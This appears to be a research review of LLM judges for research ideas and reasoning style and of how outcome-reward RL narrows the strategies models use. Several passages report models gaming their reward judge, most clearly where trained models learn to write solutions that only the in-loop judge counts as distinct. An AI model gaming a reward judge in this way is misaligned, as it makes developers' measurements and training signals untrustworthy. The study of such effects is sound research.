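A judge can also be steady without being good. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 when it could see papers from the field, but it never scored the stronger version higher. Ji and colleagues think it gave nearly everything the same score.

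Letting a judge reason before it answers seems to make it less biased. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested judges for several biases, including a preference for longer answers. In the length test, the judge's average consistency was 73.86 when it didn't reason first. Reasoning first made it more robust against every bias tested, by 5 to 12 points on a difficult set of chat questions.

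Some judges are less sensitive to wording. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rated critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments, and its ratings hardly changed when the critiques were paraphrased. The difference may come from the kind of rewriting, since a paraphrase usually keeps a text's tone, whereas most of SciStyleBench's versions deliberately add confidence or hype.

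Wording can also mislead a judge that only sorts solutions by strategy. Lee and colleagues found that a judge given a simple prompt often split one approach into several because of differences in notation or formatting.

### Unfamiliar ideas in any wording

Measuring a strategy error directly would require varying how familiar a strategy is while keeping its wording and effectiveness fixed. None of these studies does that, and the closest evidence is about novelty.

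Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, the novelty benchmark in *Is this Idea Novel?*, from peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point on novelty, and converted the average scores to the five levels described earlier. Seven models then judged 277 test ideas, given the rubric and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

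The paper measures accuracy by macro F1, the average of five scores, one for each level. Each score combines the share of the judge's picks for that level that are right with the share of the ideas at that level that the judge finds. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100, but picking levels at random would score about 18.5, calculated from the number of ideas at each level. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 levels on average, while a judge that answered 3 every time would have been off by 0.86.

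The models mostly chose novelty levels 3 and 4. None of them correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel at all, and GPT-5 also missed all 34 that reviewers placed at the highest level.

The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and almost never made an unsupported claim. A developer who checked the judge by reading its explanations would probably trust it too much. Some of the resemblance may be artificial, because one language model merged the reviewers' comments into the reference explanations and another compared the models' explanations with them.

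If a developer used such a judge to reward novelty, a radically new idea would get about the same reward as a mildly new one. Missing a deserved bonus is less serious than being penalized, but GRPO could magnify even a small mistaken difference between the scores.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, comes closer to research strategies by testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A system built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence.

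Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. Given the small number of pairs, the other 18 were within the margin of error of chance. Since one model wrote all the proposals, differences in wording probably explain less here than in SciStyleBench.

In the most relevant result, reported in an appendix, Baig and colleagues separately asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was newer. The answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' choices, but at only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own choices. So the models could recognise a kind of novelty that was associated with expert approval, but they gave it little or no credit when choosing. This resembles a strategy error, although most of the models ignored novelty and only one, Claude Opus 5, leaned noticeably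 against it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites similar evidence that language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by 17 percentage points on average. A judge with this bias could underrate a strategy that works by reframing the problem. This sample is very small, and the whole benchmark covers only 50 proposals.

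There is also evidence that judges don't generally prefer the familiar. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary models. Human readers' preferences varied, but the judge chose the story by DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, in 19 of 20 pairs. The reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models used as a judge, so familiar phrasing doesn't seem to explain the preference. A familiar plot still might, and stories are very different from research strategies.

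### Experts have preferences too

Most of these studies treat expert opinion as the correct answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined that opinion on a large scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to rate their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

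The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. They were also more willing to adopt these ideas, even after the analysis accounted for those ratings. In the decision to adopt an idea, its rated likelihood of being true had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

This could be a strategy error by the scientists, but they had already worked on their own hypotheses, so they may have had good reason to think similar ones were safer. The study doesn't follow up the ideas they turned down, so it doesn't show whether any would have worked.

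Language models reproduced the scientists' ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rubric, sometimes with a description of the scientist to imitate, and no correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.35. The models' scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, much as in RINoBench. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 9.

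An earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), found experts more welcoming to novelty. It had 49 natural language processing researchers write one idea each, and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote every idea in a common style to keep wording from influencing the result. In a small check, experts could then tell the AI ideas from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

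In a study by Si and colleagues, 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews and rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.725 with novelty and only 0.097 with feasibility. The experts didn't agree with each other very well. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56.1% of the choices. Language model judges agreed with 43.3% to 53.3%.

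A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the high ratings were deserved. It randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote up the results in a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

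| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas scored clearly higher before the experiments and lower afterwards, although the final differences aren't statistically significant when each idea's scores are averaged into one. In most cases, the scores before and after were only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to receive lower excitement scores once someone had tried them.

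Both sets of scores came from human reviewers and don't directly measure success, but the second set of reviewers could see experimental results. A judge that matched the first reviewers perfectly would still have rewarded many ideas that later disappointed. This mistake is the opposite of a strategy error, because the judge overrates ideas that don't work. It can still harm an effective strategy, since trying overrated ideas leaves the model fewer attempts for better ones.

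### Judges trained to agree with experts

These weaknesses appear mostly in judges that were given only a prompt. Training a judge on expert ratings gives considerably better results.

Bao and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B to predict which of two ideas the same scientist had rated higher. The biology version was right on unseen pairs 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best general reward model they tested scored between 49% and 55%. For a human comparison, they used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, in which two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

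The trained judge did better than that, but the reviewers were comparing different material, so the figures don't show that it is better than a person at the same task. It also learned to predict the scientists' opinions. Scientists think ideas like their own are more likely to be true, so a judge that reproduces their probability ratings will presumably reproduce that preference. Closer agreement with experts could then worsen the strategy errors a developer is worried about.

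Giving a model examples of expert judgments, without training it, can have a similar effect. When Baig and colleagues did this, accuracy improved for some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. One model counted heavy use of synthetic data against a proposal, citing the researcher's tendency to mark down such proposals. A style judge calibrated this way would be scoring types of strategy.

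A judge that does well on one kind of material may fail on another. In their first study, Si and colleagues rewrote conference papers as proposals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell the accepted ones from the rejected ones 71.4% of the time. The same ranking method reached only 53.3% agreement with experts on the study's own ideas.

To reduce errors caused by wording, Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify a text's style and flag what the judge should discount. With it, the four general-purpose judges recognised the stronger idea in 75.9% of pairs, up from 50.4%, and preferred a plain strong idea to a persuasive weak one in 89.9%, up from 55.4%. They remained almost as sensitive to wording, however, with the style bias index falling only from 0.566 to 0.501. Simply prompting the judges to consider the influence of style raised the index slightly, to 0.581.

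*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the most encouraging result. It trained Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of arguments with a single digit from 0 to 9, using an expert's rating of each critique as the target. The training data came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated each critique for the centrality of the point it attacks, the strength of the attack, correctness, clarity and irrelevant material.

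The error measure was how often, with some weighting, the judge ranked two critiques in the wrong order. On critiques kept out of training, the trained judge closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, and improved in all five ways of dividing the data. Much of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques written by language models. In one test set, the original model gave 29% of these a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, although the expert had rated them 0.1 or lower. The trained model scored none of them that high.

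The judge's improvement persisted when the experimenters reworded the critiques, which is evidence against the possibility that it had merely learned to distrust the fluent style of language models. The result rules out simple memory for particular phrases, but a judge could still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. On Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the original judge in two of the five divisions. The experimenters suspect that they stopped training too early. When they trained the judge longer in another division, where it had already improved on the original in both languages, its errors fell further in both.

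Paraphrasing barely changed the original model's ratings, yet the model greatly overrated bad critiques. Checking a judge by rewording its inputs would have missed that problem, and would miss errors in how it rates strategies for the same reason. Most of the improvement from training was in recognising poor work, so the result doesn't show whether a judge can recognise a good but unfamiliar approach. The experimenters suggest training models against the judge next, and expect that stopping them from exploiting its weaknesses will be a major challenge.

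## Experiments with outcome reward alone: how much narrowing occurs without a style judge

Outcome reward on its own already narrows models, often severely, and a style judge is responsible only for the loss beyond that.

### Fewer answers, even on the training problems

Song and colleagues pooled all the attempts a model made at each problem during a GRPO training run, which samples a fixed number of rollouts per problem on every pass through the training set. They then drew the same number of attempts from the unmodified reference model and compared the two sets, counting the problems with at least one correct answer and the different final answers to each problem. They did this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on 7,500 easier mathematics problems and 3,840 harder ones.

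At first, the model being trained solved more problems than the reference model, because it quickly became reliable on the easier ones. Its progress then slowed, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems than the reference model had with the same number of attempts.

The model also gave fewer different answers to problems it had never solved. If it learned each problem separately, training would have left its answers to those problems unchanged. This is the evidence for the earlier claim that narrowing spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones.

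Final answers indicate strategies only roughly. One strategy can produce two wrong answers through different arithmetic errors, and two strategies that reach the same right answer count once. The experiment shows a narrower search but is only indirect evidence that the model tried fewer methods.

Song and colleagues then tried rewarding variety in answers. One bonus is 1/√N, where N is how often the answer has already come up for that problem. It helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve its test results. Subtracting a constant from this bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward until its fourth appearance and loses reward after that. Another method uses only the current group of rollouts and penalises an answer for every other rollout that repeats it.

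| Pass@32 on test problems | GRPO, best point in training | GRPO, end of training | Rarity bonus minus constant, end | Repetition penalty, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier training set | 46.5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama, harder training set | 47.4% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, easier training set | 63.4% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, harder training set | 62.7% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

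At the end of training, the repetition penalty scored one to five points higher than plain GRPO in all four settings, but it never reached plain GRPO's best score. Most of the variety it added was on problems the model couldn't solve, where the number of different answers in a group of eight attempts rose from 4.8 to 5.4. On solved problems, the number stayed at 2.3.

### Counting strategies directly

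Strategies are easier to count in database queries, because a program can identify the method from the query's structure. For example, one query might join two tables, while another filters the first table with a nested search. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such queries, separately using GRPO and three methods meant to preserve variety or raise pass@k. After only 100 training steps, the four resulting models still produced 34% to 39% of the reference model's correct strategies on questions like those in training, and 30% to 37% on unfamiliar databases.

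Some of that loss is due to chance. A strategy that the reference model uses once in 128 attempts would be missing from a fresh set of 128 about 37% of the time, even without training. Chance explains much less of the decline in the reference model's most common strategies. After training, nearly all of them appeared on a smaller share of questions, with drops of as much as 28 percentage points.

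Pass@k did not show the loss in one case. A model trained with a method called MaxRL had lost more than 60% of the strategies but scored 73.7% at pass@128, against 73.6% for the reference model. Moussa and colleagues kept about 60% of the strategies with their own method, which collects varied correct solutions before training and then keeps training the model on them.

This narrowing seems odd under the earlier theory, which predicts that two strategies with equal rewards should keep their original ratio at the optimum. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, explain it by how training approaches the optimum. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on outcome reward.) Suppose eight rollouts in a group of 16 succeed, six by algebra and two by geometry. Each success gets the same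 reward, but algebra is reinforced six times and geometry twice. Algebra then appears more often in the next group and is reinforced more often again. Once geometry is rare, almost no groups include it, so training has little chance to bring it back.

Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. In some tasks, solutions are different routes to the same result, and in others, such as colouring a graph, they are different valid results. They measured the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, which doesn't rise just because a model gets more answers right. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered this chance in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. On the Python task, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

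d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly in 1,024 attempts at 128 problems, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The test can't tell how much of this came from outcome reward. It does mean that a style experiment starting from such a model would have little variety left to lose, and could find no narrowing for that reason alone.

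### Research ideas that always run

The experiment closest to the case of an automated researcher is in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that proposed research ideas in plain language. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment. The reward came from the result, and no judge rated the ideas.

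In the nanoGPT task, the ideas were changes to a program that trains a small language model for 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the small model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the code failed to run, the reward was 0.

Two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals before training and 119 of 128 at epoch 68. One replaced a component that rescales the numbers inside the network (RMSNorm) with a common alternative (LayerNorm), and the other averaged the small model's parameters over its training.

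This happens because the reward depends much more on whether the code runs than on how much an idea lowers the loss. The unmodified program reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea in the study, which Claude Opus 4.5 found in a separate search without training, reached 3.141, which gives 0.318. That improvement adds only 0.011 to the reward, while getting the code to run at all adds about 0.3. An idea that good would have to run more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a change that does nothing and never fails.

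The model's behaviour fits this calculation, since its thinking before each idea became much shorter during training. Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed the longest thinking ran less often than those that followed the shortest. They suspect long thinking led to complicated ideas that were harder to implement.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. Since ideas that fail to run count as zero, much of that rise could come from more ideas running rather than from better ideas. The best reward in each batch went up and down without a clear trend. In a second task, improving a program that trains a model in mathematics, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, and the best result again showed no clear upward trend. The best result matters more for research, because one breakthrough is worth more than many safe changes.

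Si and colleagues briefly tried three remedies on the mathematics task. Showing the model earlier ideas made no clear difference. Rewarding length kept the model's thinking from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. Penalising ideas whose wording overlapped with the previous batch kept the wording varied but did not clearly improve the results.

If this reward had included a legibility judge, it would have been easy to attribute the collapse to the judge, because simple ideas are also easy to read.

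### Can outcome reward add strategies?

In the experiments described so far, outcome reward has only removed strategies. Researchers disagree about whether it can create new ones. If it can, a style reward could also do harm by preventing a useful strategy from ever appearing.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the main case that training only concentrates a model on solutions it could already reach. They compared trained models with their reference models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the reference models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter reference model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a run they followed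 closely, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

More recently, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reported similar evidence from 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but it solved each of them at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts.

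One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that training then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model could solve. The reference model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the hand check covered few problems.

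One of their results doesn't fit the theory well. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. A penalty that weak should do little to preserve rare solutions, but that doesn't explain why adding it would lower pass@128.

The best evidence that outcome reward can produce new strategies comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers built a puzzle in which a model shortens a string of letters by applying rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They trained a small model from scratch on single steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. They limited its output to 256 tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes), too few to solve the harder puzzles one step at a time.

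The original model solved none of the puzzles on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model solved puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and a program confirmed that these shortcuts followed from the rules. The shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations.

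Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, simplify logic circuits. Before outcome training, the model rarely solved the circuits that were too long for the limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, using at least one valid shortcut every time. It also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

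These tasks are artificial, and each shortcut combines steps the model already knew. But a combination that the original model practically never produces is a new strategy for anyone using the model. In another case, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a Qwen model failed every problem in a family of synthetic programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, then solved the whole family after training in stages. The same paper cites ProRL, an unusually long training run that improved results on puzzles where the original model had been weak.

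The two sides mostly studied different situations. Yue and colleagues used standard benchmarks, where the reference model already had methods that worked, so training could increase reward by making the model use those methods more often. In the letter puzzle, the old method no longer fitted, and only a new one could earn reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems a model never solves provide no learning signal, which is why new strategies seem to need easier problems to build on. The letter puzzle included easier problems, since 60% of its training puzzles fitted within the limit.

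*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary outcome training. In a single run, the model learned to solve some problems that the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others that the reference model could solve. Some of the gains later disappeared. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones.

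### What a style-reward study has to compare

Because outcome reward alone can cause losses this large, a style-reward study needs the second model described earlier, trained identically but without the judge. Suppose a model trained on both rewards kept 33% of its original strategies, while one trained on outcome reward alone kept 36%, as in the database experiment. The judge would then account for three percentage points of the loss, but a comparison with only the reference model would make it seem responsible for the loss of two thirds of the strategies.

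The second model is also needed to notice a strategy that the judge kept from developing. A judge that rewards spelling out every step might give a low rating to reasoning that goes straight from "bae" to "a", and the model trained with that judge might never learn the shortcut. Comparing that model with the reference model wouldn't reveal this, because the reference model didn't use the shortcut either.

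The model trained with a style judge and the model trained on outcome reward alone need the same number of training steps. Narrowing grows with training, as Yue and colleagues saw in pass@256 and Lee and colleagues saw in approach coverage. New strategies can also take thousands of steps to appear. If the style run stopped early, it could look harmless simply because it had less time to narrow.

Equal steps don't guarantee equal accuracy, however, and a model with more correct solutions has more chances to show different strategies. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) therefore compares two training methods only on the 441 problems where each gave at least eight correct solutions in 32 attempts. It counts the strategies in exactly eight correct solutions from each method. One method produced 0.37 (16%) more strategies per problem than the other. Using the same number of solutions makes the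 count fair, but requiring eight excludes the hard problems, where losing a strategy matters most. A study would still need pass@k for those.

Two runs with the same number of steps don't necessarily learn the same amount. A style score produces updates even from groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, while outcome reward alone does not, so the style run could narrow faster just because it updates more often. A third run could check for this by shuffling the judge's scores among the rollouts in each group, which keeps the extra updates but stops the scores from tracking style.

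## Experiments that reward a judge's rating

No published experiment appears to have compared the strategies a model tries when rewarded for a judge's rating of its reasoning style with those it tries under outcome reward alone. Several of the closest experiments train a model to propose research ideas that a judge rates as novel or important, but they mostly report ratings, not counts of strategies. Three others count strategies, but their judge sorts solutions by method so that rare methods can earn more reward, and it doesn't rate how the solutions read. These three test the case most favourable to variety, because the judge's reward is meant to preserve it. Even so, in one of them the model used fewer strategies than with outcome reward alone. In another it used more. In the third it used somewhat more than the untrained model, but strategies under outcome reward alone weren't counted.

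A reward for presentation doesn't have to make a model's outputs less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of a model trained on different rewards. Averaged over 15 tasks, the version rewarded for following instructions, which the paper classes as a reward for format, kept 99% of the original model's output diversity. The version rewarded for code kept 88%, and the one rewarded for mathematics fell in between. A format instruction resembles the threshold described earlier, since almost any method can satisfy it. But following an instruction is simpler than writing reasoning that reads well, and the percentages measure differences between outputs, which may be differences in wording rather than method.

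### Rewarding variety in the text

Lee and colleagues first tested two existing methods that try to preserve variety without a judge. DQO turns each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rewards a group of solutions more when their lists differ more. DIVER gives each correct solution a bonus for differing from the others in its group. One version compares the wording, and the other counts equations that no other solution contains.

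The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Accuracy was measured on OlympiadBench, a harder collection, and approach coverage was measured on MATH problems that allow several methods.

| Training | Pass@1, 3B model | Pass@32, 3B model | cov@16, 3B model | cov@16, 7B model |
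|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.884 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer strategies than the model it started from. On the 3B model, repeat runs don't support the slight advantage that DQO and the equation bonus seemed to have over plain GRPO in preserving strategies. Over three runs each, GRPO averaged 1.71 strategies and the other methods between 1.61 and 1.75, with standard deviations of roughly 0.1. On the 7B model, all three variety methods ended with fewer strategies than GRPO.

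DIVER preserved the kind of variety it rewards. Between steps 25 and 100, the wording bonus made solutions more different from one another, but 80.6% of the increase came from solutions that used the same approach. In the sum-of-squares problem, for example, one rollout could substitute y = 4 − x and another x = 4 − y. They would earn a bonus because their equations differ, even though both complete the same square.

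Training the 3B model for 200 steps narrowed it further. Coverage fell to 1.45 with either GRPO or the wording bonus. DQO kept coverage at 1.59, but its pass@1 was no better than at step 100.

### Rewarding strategies directly

Wording and equations are poor proxies for strategy, so Lee and colleagues then tried to reward strategy directly. The in-loop judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, sorted the correct solutions in each group by approach. Each correct solution received a bonus that depended on n, the number of solutions sharing its approach. The researchers tried three formulas for the bonus: 1/√n, a smoothed version, √(3/(n + 2)), and 1/n.

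If six of eight correct solutions use algebra and two use geometry, the first formula gives each algebraic solution 0.41 and each geometric one 0.71. But the judge's mistakes can also raise the reward. Suppose all eight solutions use algebra. Each should get 0.35, but if differences in notation lead the judge to sort them into four pairs, each gets 0.71, as much as if the model had really used four methods. Learning to change the notation is presumably much easier than learning a new method.

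The experimenters trained only the 3B model this way. GPT-5.2, whose labels they had checked against human ones, served as the held-out judge.

| Training of the 3B model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | cov@16, held-out judge | cov@16, in-loop judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.499 | 1.786 |
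| Bonus of 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.492 | 1.708 |

The held-out judge, GPT-5.2, counted fewer strategies after training with any of the three bonuses than after plain GRPO. With the 1/√n bonus, its count fell by 38% during training, while the count from Qwen, the in-loop judge, fell by only 18%. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Qwen did in the untrained model and the GRPO model, but fewer in every model trained on Qwen's labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned to write solutions that only the in-loop judge treats as distinct.

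The bonus had little effect on the in-loop count either, which was between 1.66 and 1.79 strategies for the three models, compared with 1.70 for GRPO. So the models kept losing strategies much as they would have under GRPO, rather than steadily raising the judge's count as the word "exploit" might suggest. Part of the variety that remained was recognised only by Qwen.

The amount of extra loss the judge caused is also uncertain. Each formula had only one run, and the results were 0.21 to 0.28 strategies below the average of the three GRPO runs, or about two to three standard deviations. Independent judges can also disagree by almost that much. For the model trained with DIVER's wording bonus, GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 strategies and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.76. The published Claude counts don't include the three models trained on the judge's labels.

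The loss was not visible in the accuracy scores. Pass@32 was about the same as with GRPO and higher than before training, and pass@1 was slightly higher than with GRPO.

A separate test suggests how much the lost strategies could have helped. Lee and colleagues had models solve problems by prescribed methods, then compared sets of 16 solutions that differed only in how many methods they covered. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most common answer in a set was right 64.9% of the time when the set covered four methods and 58.1% when it covered one.

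They had more success with training on examples than with the judge's reward. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solved each problem by three different methods, and a second copy on responses that presented a single method in three formats: numbered steps, compact equations and detailed prose. When asked for a single solution, the two copies were about equally accurate. When they wrote three in a row, the first copy averaged 67.6% on OlympiadBench and the second 55.5%, although the difference was much smaller on AIME, another competition. The benefit was 11.7 percentage points on problems where the model could carry out the alternative methods. Where it couldn't, the benefit was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance, so losing a strategy matters mainly if the model was able to use it.

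### Two experiments that report more strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, also had a judge sort rollouts by strategy, but used its labels differently. They calculated each rollout's advantage from the outcome reward alone, as in GRPO, then divided it by f^α, where f is the number of rollouts in the group that use the same strategy and α is a setting between 0 and 1.

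This counteracts the tendency of a common strategy to crowd out an equally good one. In the earlier example, six rollouts succeed by algebra and two by geometry, so GRPO reinforces algebra three times as much as geometry. If the failed rollouts all use other methods and α is 1, each algebraic success is weighted by 1/6 and each geometric success by 1/2, so the two strategies receive the same total reinforcement.

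The division also applies to failures. If seven rollouts use a common method and one uses a rare method, each failure by the common method receives a seventh of its usual penalty, while a failure by the rare method receives the full penalty. With α at 1, a strategy gains only if its success rate is above the group's average. The formula protects rare strategies that already work well, but it doesn't encourage the model to keep trying one that usually fails.

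Hu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and medical problems. They report that their method gave higher pass@k than GRPO at most sampling budgets, especially from about 32 attempts upward. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, pass@k averaged over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts was 0.335, against 0.273 for GRPO and 0.302 for the untrained model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the same average was 0.291, above GRPO's 0.273 but no better than the untrained model's.

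The researchers counted strategies by collecting human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merging those that shared the same idea, and checking which ideas appeared among each model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more ideas than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it covered all five human ideas, while the untrained model covered two.

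This is better evidence than another judge's count, but the comparison favours the model with more correct solutions. Suppose three ideas account for 60%, 25% and 15% of a model's correct solutions. Three correct solutions would cover 1.90 ideas on average and six would cover 2.44, even though the model's preferences haven't changed. The comparison also doesn't include a GRPO model, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the judge's labels.

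*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of rollouts. It forms every possible set of a given size from a group's rollouts, and scores each set by multiplying its average outcome reward by the number of distinct strategies in it, divided by the set's size. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

Suppose seven of eight rollouts solve a problem by algebra and the eighth tries geometry and fails. If Poly-EPO scores the rollouts in sets of four, a set containing only algebra scores 1 × 1/4, or 0.25, while a set containing the geometric attempt scores 3/4 × 2/4, or 0.375. The failed attempt gets a positive advantage of 0.06, and each algebraic success gets about −0.01. Standard GRPO would give the failed attempt an advantage of −2.65. Poly-EPO can thus keep a model trying a strategy that doesn't work yet, provided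 that other rollouts succeed.

Orney and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. The number of distinct strategies among correct rollouts rose steadily during training, whereas under GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. Pass@k also improved more with additional attempts than under GRPO.

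The judge used in training also counted the strategies, so the rise in their number could have the same cause as the gap between Lee and colleagues' two judges. The pass@k results don't have that problem, and neither does the finding that solutions to the same problem began to differ at an earlier word than under GRPO. However, an early difference in wording isn't necessarily a difference in strategy.

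In a simpler test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to find any pair of numbers satisfying an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Each pair counted as a separate strategy, so labeling the strategies didn't require anyone to interpret the text. In this task and another on multiplication, GRPO settled on one successful strategy, while Orney and colleagues report more than five times as many with their method. But a model can find two different pairs using the same approach, so the equation task measures variety in answers more than in strategies.

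### What might explain the disagreement

| | Lee and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Orney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of trained model | 3B | 7B and 8B | 4B in the main experiment |
| Size of in-loop judge | 35B | 32B or 72B | 4B |
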